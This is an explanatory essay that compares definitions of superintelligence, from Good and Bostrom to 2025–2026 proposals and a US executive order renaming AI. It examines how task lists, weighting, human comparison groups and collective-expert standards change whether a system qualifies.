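# Superintelligence as AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, and what it could do in hacking, persuasion and the economy

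## What superintelligence has been taken to mean

Superintelligence usually means an intellect, in practice nearly always an artificial one, that outperforms people at almost all mental work. Writers set different thresholds for it. Under a common working definition, whose threshold is fairly low, an AI is superintelligent if it does better than almost all humans at almost all tasks.

By this definition, an AI is superintelligent if, on a very large share of the tasks in some task set, it scores higher than a very large share of the people in some reference group. Testing a real system against the definition means specifying the task set, the reference group and a figure for each "almost all". Neither the size of the AI's lead nor its price matters, so a system that did every job slightly better than people do, at ten times their wages, would still qualify.

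The two "almosts" in the definition can admit an AI that is worse than the professionals in every trade. In an economy of 1,000 trades, each practised by one adult in 1,000, an AI could beat everyone at each trade except the people who practise it. It would meet the definition by doing better than 99.9% of adults at every trade, yet a customer who could hire a professional would never choose it on quality. Whether that AI should be called superintelligent depends on who belongs in the comparison group, which the definition leaves open.

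### From Good to the 2025 statement

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people and could design still better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good quotes).

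That argument depends heavily on Good's high bar. His definition exempts no intellectual activity, so a machine that meets it must also be better than people at designing machines. Under the working definition, machine design could be one of the few tasks at which people still do better, so the definition alone gives no reason to expect an explosion. Anyone who wants to reach Good's conclusion from this weaker premise has to show separately that AI research is among the tasks the AI has mastered.

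In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind ranged from dealing with other people to wisdom and creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual could, but in his view they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks. His example is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

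Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters to people. This wording replaces "the best human brains" in his earlier definition with "humans", which makes the comparison vaguer, and "smarter" with "cognitive performance", which is easier to measure. The book also lists the six abilities that would matter most to a superintelligence seeking power, including hacking, social manipulation and economic productivity.

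The phrase closest to the working definition comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, though he did not offer it as a definition of superintelligence. In late January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong models at low cost, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for keeping advanced chips out of China. He wrote that companies would keep spending more on training until they reached AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". He thought this would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

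Amodei's own terms in that essay are "powerful AI models" and "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, he compared the effect to the arrival of a country of 10 million polymaths, each able to win a Nobel Prize in any field. That is a much higher standard than his phrase sets. A competent chemistry graduate knows more chemistry than almost all humans but is nowhere near winning a Nobel Prize. An AI at the graduate's level in every subject would be extraordinary and would fit the phrase, but it would fall short of the geniuses he describes.

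The strictest recent definition appears in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. According to its preamble, many leading AI companies aim to build, within the coming decade, superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, from people as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

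The "all humans" standard appears only in the preamble, as a description of what companies want. The sentence that people signed does not define superintelligence, so a legislature that adopted it would have to write a definition. If it used the preamble's wording, an AI that still lost to the best human specialists in a fifth of all fields would not be prohibited, however far ahead it was in the others.

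| Formulation | Breadth of tasks | Humans compared | Margin required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Anyone, "however clever" | Far ahead |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | Much smarter |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | "Humans", not further specified | Greatly ahead |
| Amodei, 2025 | Almost all things | Almost all humans | Any |
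| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significant |
| Working definition | Almost all tasks | Almost all humans | Any |

The six definitions cover a similar range of tasks, though only Good's allows no exceptions. They differ mainly over which people an AI must outperform and by how much. An AI that beat everyone except the best hundred specialists in each field would fit Amodei's phrase and the working definition, but not Good's definition, Bostrom's of 1998 or the Statement's. Some writers use a stricter test and require a superintelligence to outdo large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually all tasks (the collective standard).

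### Narrow systems, human-level AGI and superintelligence

Some machines already outperform every human at particular tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and the best chess programs have long been stronger than any human player. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Such systems can meet even the strictest definitions of superintelligence on whom a system must outperform and by how much, but they fail on breadth, since neither Deep Blue nor AlphaFold could draft a letter.

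Human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that performs about as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Bostrom treated it as a separate, earlier stage and asked how quickly superintelligence would follow. Given the same tasks and the same people, any AI that meets the working definition of superintelligence is also at least a human-level AGI, because it outperforms the typical person. But a human-level AGI need not be superintelligent, since many people are better than the typical person at any given task.

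People use these terms loosely. When Amodei's essay came out, the technology site BGR took "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to be his version of AGI. Other people would call the same system superintelligent. Forecasts of "AGI by 2028" and "superintelligence by 2028" may therefore refer to the same kind of system. Readers can only tell by checking which tasks each forecaster meant, which people the system would outperform, and by how much.

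### Performance, and nothing else

All these definitions concern what a system can do. Bostrom said explicitly that his leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and in a *FAQ* of August 1998 he added a human brain with extra circuitry. Good believed that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and he modified the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb to propose how the brain stores memory and meaning. His definition would still hold if these ideas about how to build such a machine proved wrong.

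AI companies have taken a rather different route, which does not require a theory of meaning. Amodei describes training a system on growing amounts of internet text, then improving its reasoning with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the system for good results. Scaling up this training has smoothly improved performance across a range of cognitive tasks.

The definition also leaves out goals. An AI that answers questions and then stops could in principle qualify, and so could one that pursues its own project for months. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that almost any final goal can go together with almost any level of intelligence, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, people who know that a system is superintelligent know what it could achieve if it tried, but very little about what it will try to do. However, if the tasks include long jobs, such as running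 a business for a year, a qualifying system must at least be able to keep pursuing a goal that somebody has given it.

### The word in the politics of 2026

For most of its history, the term was used mainly by philosophers, futurists and, later, a few AI companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped found the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In September 2026, the United States government began using the term officially, with a different meaning.

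President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a week after Walker (2026) reported the plan on 22 September in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. The order directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in everything from websites to policy documents, though not in statutes. Technology executives signed their own "SI" accord as the order came out, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

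The order takes its definition from an existing federal statute on artificial intelligence. The statute covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Email spam filters and film recommendation software both fit that description. The law firm Wiley (2026) concluded in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order changes federal terminology but not the legal scope. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

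The official term has no entry in any column of the table above. It renames a whole field of technology, not a level of performance within it, so it doesn't specify how wide a range of tasks an AI must do well, which people it must outperform, or by how much. Trump has defended the term as a better description of what AI has become. "It's not artificial, it's super," Giella reports him saying on 4 December.

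Other politicians have kept to the older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, by which they mean one type of very advanced AI (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 23 September 2026). If the ban used the executive order's definition, it would also cover spam filters. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". According to Giella, Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would not use "SI" either, except for a model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

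Company leaders also use the word for something much stronger. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". None of the definitions in the table requires such a margin, and it is hard to say what would meet it, since there is no agreed unit for measuring how much smarter one mind is than another. Giella notes that the industry typically writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words. The spelling is a useful but unreliable first clue to which meaning a writer intends.

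### Models, agents, copies and benchmarks

Two basic terms help in judging whether any present system comes near the working definition. A model is the very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training produces and that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Typically a developer connects a model to a web browser, a code editor or a company's files, and the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. The same model can answer a single question in one product and spend hours repairing software in another.

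A copy is one running instance of a model. Because the weights are just data, an operator with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once, all with the same abilities and each on a different job. People can't be copied this way, so training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another and sometimes with people. Amodei illustrates the effect of scale with made-up scores: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%. A benchmark score measures performance on the tasks in the set, and how well it predicts performance on other work depends on how similar that work is.

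Companies also differ in how they release models. Most of the strongest are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, which was one of the models that prompted Amodei's essay. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, add safeguards or withdraw it. Users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

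## Which tasks count, and how they are weighed

A test of the working definition needs a set of tasks, a weight for each task, and a pass mark, which is the share of the total weight that the AI must win. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar point formally by defining AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over that family, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and tools. Under this definition, a claim of generality that leaves these open is undefined rather than false.

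Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status, if the change moves weight onto tasks where its performance collapses. How much this matters in practice depends on the pass mark. If an AI must win 90% of the total weight, moving one percentage point from tasks it wins to tasks it loses would make a system on 90.5% fail, but not one on 97%. If the AI had to win every task, adding a single task it loses would make it fail, however little that task counted. The "almost" in the working definition guards against this.

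### Every task a computer could set

The most inclusive list of tasks is infinitely long. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter condensed dozens of informal definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two fair coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. An agent that always guesses "one" is right half the time, while an agent that guesses at random is right a third of the time.

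The Legg–Hutter measure adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence score.
- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, provided the total reward stays finite.
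- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it.

Each environment's weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), so each extra bit of program halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. This tilt towards simple environments is partly forced because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, it is impossible to average over infinitely many environments with equal weights. Under this weighting, any single environment detailed enough to resemble a real job gets almost no weight.

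No computer can calculate the score, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for each environment. Proving that a 300-bit program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure "only a theoretical definition" and proposes a version that can be run on real agents.

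The weights also depend on the choice of programming language or, strictly, of reference machine. For example, chess is a very simple environment in a language with a built-in chess command. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but 20 extra bits cut a weight by a factor of about a million. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested a criterion such as picking the machine with the fewest internal states. That would settle the choice by convention, but it gives no reason to think the resulting weights match anything people care about.

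The formula includes no comparison with humans and no threshold, so by itself it does not define when an AI becomes superintelligent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it only as background in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote. They argue that it shows intelligence lies on a continuum, so they can discuss superintelligence without an exact threshold. For anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest counting only tasks of "current and future human interest". That is sensible, but someone must still decide which tasks qualify.

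### A battery of cognitive abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for it with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten domains, each worth 10 points, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on more than a century of statistical work on test results.

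| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but they show how much the weights matter. If long-term memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 51. If that domain were dropped, the total would rise to 63. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and that the total would not reveal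 the resulting "kind of amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores.

Another drawback of the battery for measuring superintelligence is that its maximum score is 100 points. A system that scores 100 has matched a highly proficient educated adult on everything tested, but the score can't show how far the system exceeds that level. Applying the working definition with these tests would require comparing the AI with the distribution of human results on each test and counting how many people it beats.

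### Paid work

Another approach takes the list of tasks from the labour market. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005 that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to "perform the tasks for which humans get paid", a line quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's Charter similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Wages are a natural way to weight these tasks, with each counting in proportion to what employers spend on having people do it.

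Weighing tasks by economic value ties the result to something society cares about. Aguilera Briones (2026) grants this in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, but objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mental abilities, and some demanding mental work has no labour market. For example, a parent earns nothing for settling a quarrel between two children, so that skill would carry no weight.

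AI also changes the wages used to weigh tasks. Once an AI translates documents for pennies, employers spend less on translators, and translation shrinks as a share of the wage bill. The tasks AI does best would therefore lose weight, and a system's score would fall even though the system had not changed. Fixing the weights at a particular date prevents this. Aguilera Briones mentions one threshold of this kind from forecasting and risk work, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

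### A coverage rule

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sets an explicit threshold for superintelligence. It sorts test tasks into families and compares the AI with teams of human experts on each family. The AI covers a family if its average lead over the experts is at least about two standard errors, a margin that would seldom arise by chance. To count as superintelligent, the AI must cover at least 95% of families and meet several other conditions, including evidence that it keeps improving itself.

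A lead can be statistically clear but small. The standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. The AI then needs an average lead of 0.04 in a family of 25 tasks, but only 0.01 in a family of 400. A tester can therefore turn a trivial advantage into a pass by adding tasks.

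The rule is also inconsistent as Chojecki first states it. It requires 95% coverage, but it also requires the AI to reach the margin on every family, which would make coverage 100%. Chojecki notes this and says he keeps the 95% "as a reminder". An AI with one persistent weakness could pass the 95% version but would fail the 100% version.

### The same system, passing and failing

If every task on a list of 100 counts equally and the pass mark is 90%, an AI that does better than people at 92 of the tasks scores 92% and passes.

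Suppose the tasks are weighted by wages, and employers spend $1 billion a year on each of the 92 tasks and $5 billion on each of the other eight, which might include managing staff and caring for patients. The AI is then better at tasks that account for $92 billion of the $132 billion total wage bill, or 70%, which is well short of 90%. It would fall below 90% even if the eight tasks cost, on average, only about 28% more than the others.

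Equal counting has a weakness too, because the result depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If a tester splits one of the eight lost tasks into ten smaller ones, and the AI loses all ten, it now wins 92 tasks out of 109. Its score is 84%, a fail, although neither the AI nor the work has changed. Weighting by wages avoids this problem, since splitting a task also splits the wages paid for it. That seems to me a good reason to prefer wages for economic questions, but this method gives unpaid work no weight.

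### Steps, projects and retries

A related choice is whether to count a single step or a whole project as a task. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of finishing the job is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To finish nine such jobs out of ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same arithmetic to criticize models that write one fragment of text at a time, arguing that small errors compound until long outputs go wrong.

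The calculation assumes that nobody notices or repairs a mistake. Checking changes it a lot:

- If the system spots every failed step and gets one more try at it, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job about 95% of the time.
- If it spots only half of its failed steps, the job succeeds about 59% of the time.
- If it cannot check the steps but can check the finished product, as with a proof that a computer can verify, it can start again from the beginning. Three full attempts give a 74% chance of at least one success, and ten give about 99%.

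These figures hold only if a second try is independent of the first, but an AI that failed because it misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them again. Retrying also doesn't help when a step can't be undone, such as sending money to the wrong account. Ten attempts cost ten times as much as one, so Majumdar's budget belongs in the definition of the test.

People do not fail at a constant rate either. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that they can learn within a task or have a sudden insight, so their error rate can fall, at least until boredom or fatigue sets in. A person who gets each of the first five steps right 90% of the time, and each of the remaining fifteen 99% of the time, finishes the 20-step job about 51% of the time. The AI finishes only 36% of the time, even though it does better on the first five steps, so anyone who tested only those steps would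 wrongly conclude that the AI is better at the whole job.

### Jagged abilities

In the battery above, a system got full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories. Researchers call this profile jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use, because the user cannot easily tell whether it will do well on the next task.

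One explanation is that developers spread a limited amount of training effort unevenly. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as dividing a fixed amount of effort, and shows that improving one ability can hold back others unless they share enough structure for the gains to carry over. If so, there is no reason to expect AI to be weakest at the tasks people find difficult.

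This is a problem for any test that samples tasks. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so a few hours of testing reveal much about what else a person can do. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that our intuitions about how performance carries over from one task to another are badly wrong for AI. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that the psychological tests' long record with people does not establish that they measure the same property in a machine. A jagged system therefore needs a much longer test than a person would.

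How much an AI's gaps matter depends on how the scorer combines the results. In an average, a very high score in mathematics can offset very low scores elsewhere. The working definition counts wins, so a large lead on one task cannot make up for losing another. But counting wins can mislead when tasks depend on one another. For example, an AI might get 19 steps of a 20-step job right 99% of the time and the other step only 30% of the time, while a person gets each step right 97% of the time. The AI is better at 95% of the steps, but it finishes the job 25% of the time, compared with 54% for the person.

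*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) suggests combining models with different strengths to make performance more even across tasks. If two models each win 80 tasks out of 100, and 65 of those are the same, the pair wins 95, provided something reliably sends each task to the right model. The definition also leaves open whether that pair counts as "an AI."

### Whether physical tasks belong

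The working definition refers to "tasks" rather than "cognitive tasks", so read literally it includes physical work such as plumbing. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure mental ability rather than the quality of a system's sensors and moving parts. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Chojecki lets software-only agents skip the physical part of his scale.

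Excluding physical tasks makes no difference to whether an AI can break into a computer network or change a voter's mind, but it makes a large difference to assessments of what AI could do in the economy. If half of a country's wages pay for work that somebody has to do in person, an AI without robots cannot score above 50% on a list of tasks weighted by wages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts AI's lead over experts on graduate-level science questions with household tasks, which people still do better than robots.

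The line between cognitive and physical tasks is also blurry. An AI that looks through a phone camera and tells a novice which valve to turn has done the skilled part of a boiler repair, though the novice did the manual work. A tester has to decide beforehand whether to credit the AI with the repair. The safest course is to report separate, labeled results for cognitive tasks and for all tasks.

### The case against human task lists

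Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think all such lists are the wrong starting point. They argue that evolution shaped people for a narrow range of tasks, and that people think their abilities are general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is excellent at chess by human standards but poor compared with a computer. The researchers also argue that a list of what people do leaves out useful things no person can do, and that testers who try to cover every skill will never finish.

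They propose aiming instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They add that no learning method is best for every problem (the "No Free Lunch" theorem), and that a system with finite resources does better by specialising.

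Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can be general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. I think they are right about brains, but the working definition does not depend on brains being general. It requires a system to get better results than people on a list of tasks that people have drawn up. The No Free Lunch theorem concerns performance over all possible problems, so it does not rule out one system beating humans at every task on a finite list, if necessary by handing each task to a specialist component.

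The proposal from Goldfeder and colleagues also needs a list of tasks, because somebody must choose the new skills on which to time the learner. It covers non-human tasks only if they have "utility", which they deliberately leave undefined. But part of the objection still holds, because an AI could do worse than people at a fifth of human tasks and still do things that no human can, and a score based on human tasks would not count those abilities.

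### Who fills in the blanks

Aguilera Briones has a different complaint, that performance-based definitions don't specify which tests to use, how to combine the results, or what counts as success. Someone who claims that a system meets the definition can decide these afterwards, choosing tasks the system already does well. Aguilera Briones rates definitions on five criteria, and performance-based ones get "partial" for whether anyone can turn them into a test and "low" for the other four, which include breadth and stability over time.

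He tests the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim could hold under a performance definition if the list of tasks was favourable. It failed under the psychological battery, which also compares AI with a well-educated adult but requires AI to match that adult across the whole profile of abilities.

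Defenders can reply, as he acknowledges, that if a system does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, also demanding a human-like memory unfairly changes the standard. A more direct answer is that the problem comes from leaving the tasks, weights, budget and pass mark unspecified, and anyone can fix it by publishing them before testing begins. Aguilera Briones's own criterion for breadth allows this, since it lets the person making the claim draw up the task list, as long as the list is broad and nobody quietly changes it after the results are in.

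The definition settles some cases even if it doesn't specify which tasks count or how they are weighed. A spam filter fails on any sensible list of tasks, and an AI that beat almost everyone at every task anybody could name would pass on all such lists. For systems in between, the answer depends on the list. A jagged system, which is much better at some tasks than others, is very likely to fall in this group.

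## Which humans the system is compared with

To judge whether an AI meets the working definition, people need to choose whom it must beat, even if they already have a published list of tasks and a pass mark. The usual choices, from easiest to hardest, are the typical person, the trained professional, the best individual in the field, and a large organisation.

The gaps between these groups can be enormous. The median adult could not begin to design an airliner. An aerospace engineer can design part of a wing, and the best designer alive might work out the layout of the whole aircraft, but a complete design that a regulator will certify takes a company with thousands of staff. Boeing would have no use for an AI slightly better than the median adult, but it would face serious competition from one slightly better than the whole company.

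*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that there is no such thing as "human level" because people differ so much in how well they do any given kind of mental work. It has separate grades for AI that performs like an average person, like an expert, and at or above the level of top experts. It reserves "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms the combined expertise of humanity.

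### Percentiles of skilled adults

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades an AI's performance on a task by the share of people the AI beats.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
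| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, the comparison covers only people who are literate and fluent in English. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, and they don't give an exact figure. They call a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence.

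The working definition could fall almost anywhere on this scale. If the reference group is skilled adults and "almost all" means 99%, an AI that meets the definition is at level 4, one level below what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence. If the group is everybody, the AI might be only at level 1 in many fields, because it could lose to everyone who has the skill, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 trades.

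It is easy to confuse the two groups. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Under their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and a professional illustrator might well have rated it lower. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) restates the levels as shares of "people" and drops the word "skilled", which makes every level easier to reach. The DALL-E 2 rating seems to illustrate Aguilera Briones's finding that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

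Google DeepMind has since proposed a different comparison group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and compare the results. Three of the researchers, including Shane Legg, also worked on "Levels of AGI".

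A representative sample of adults is a sensible comparison group for abilities that everyone uses, but much less so for a specialized job, because a sample of 1,000 adults would probably not include a single radiologist.

Samples also usually miss the most able people. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including someone with one-in-a-million ability, and a tester would need nearly 700,000 people for an even chance. Burnell and colleagues say that an AI at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, but they warn against concluding anything from this without further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability. Requiring the AI to beat the best person in the sample would be somewhat stricter, but a single top performer's score is statistically very uncertain.

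### From subhuman to optimal

Percentiles say nothing about how reliably an AI wins, or by how much. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a reference page written with others for the website Arbital and last updated in 2016, uses a ladder that includes both:

- **Subhuman:** worse than most humans.
- **Par-human:** about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
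- **Weakly superhuman:** better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- **Strongly superhuman:** better than all humans by a significant margin.
- **Optimal:** so good that doing better is impossible.

Deep Blue was roughly weakly superhuman at chess in 1997, when it won its match against Kasparov but lost a game. Today's chess programs are strongly superhuman. The scale needs its top level because in some tasks even the best possible player can't outperform a skilled human. Anyone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly can force a draw, so a superintelligence could not reliably beat a careful child.

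Yudkowsky counts an AI as superintelligent only if it is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The working definition is much weaker. It requires about half of what "weakly superhuman" does, since the AI must beat most people but may regularly lose to the best.

Under Yudkowsky's stricter standard, a superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no person or group could correctly predict that its estimate would be 10% too low, because it would already have made any correction they could think of. By the same standard, if people can see a better way for the AI to achieve its goals, that is strong evidence that it is not superintelligent or that they have misunderstood those goals.

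### The collective standard

An AI that outperforms every individual may still be less capable than a company. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-tier scale that year, with conversational chatbots at the bottom and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation at the top.

Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, go further and require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They chose this standard partly to avoid arguing about what counts as one AI. A system might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing it with one person would raise the question of whether to count each copy separately.

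They compare the system with the best that a large, well-coordinated group, drawn from all of humanity, could hypothetically achieve. The group may choose its best individual or a team of whatever size works best. This addresses Bostrom's point that nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, because the group would send its best talker for a conversation.

To give a sense of scale, Genewein and colleagues describe the minimum they have in mind:

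- The AI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated people, all at expert level.
- The experts spend ten years on a single problem or task.
- They have only the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources that existed in 2010.
- The AI does the same work at least about ten times faster.

If 20,000 experts worked on one problem for ten years, they would spend 200,000 working years on it. The AI would have to get a better result in a year or less. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

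The comparison limits humans to the technology of a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools improve. An engineer with modern simulation software can solve problems that the same engineer could not solve with a slide rule, so a standard based on "what humans can do" keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building a superintelligence and asking it to do the job. Experts limited to ten years and the technology of 2010 could not do that. The field of AI worked from 2010 to 2020 without building one, which gives this claim some support.

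A fixed date keeps the meaning of the word stable, but it makes the standard less useful for predicting who would win a contest. A bank's security team in 2026 has better tools than one in 2010, and it can use AI to look for flaws in the bank's software. An AI could therefore meet the collective standard and still face stronger opponents than those in the definition. Morris and colleagues discuss a similar choice in judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough. They would rather compare it with a person who has modern driver assistance than with an unaided driver, because that is the realistic alternative.

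The test is also impossible to run, because nobody can hire 20,000 experts for a decade and make them work without anything invented since 2010. In practice, a judge would have to compare the AI's results with what real companies and research fields have achieved, allowing for differences in effort and equipment.

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which an AI is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. Suppose that on some scale the experts score 50 without the AI, the AI scores 90 without the experts, and together they score 95. The AI beats the experts, but they still improve its work, so it is not superintelligent under this definition.

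They rejected this version because it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one if people can keep contributing by using AI to extend their own abilities. They also thought it would encourage people to overlook that, even if they could no longer improve an AI's reasoning, they would still have to direct it towards results that people find useful and worthwhile.

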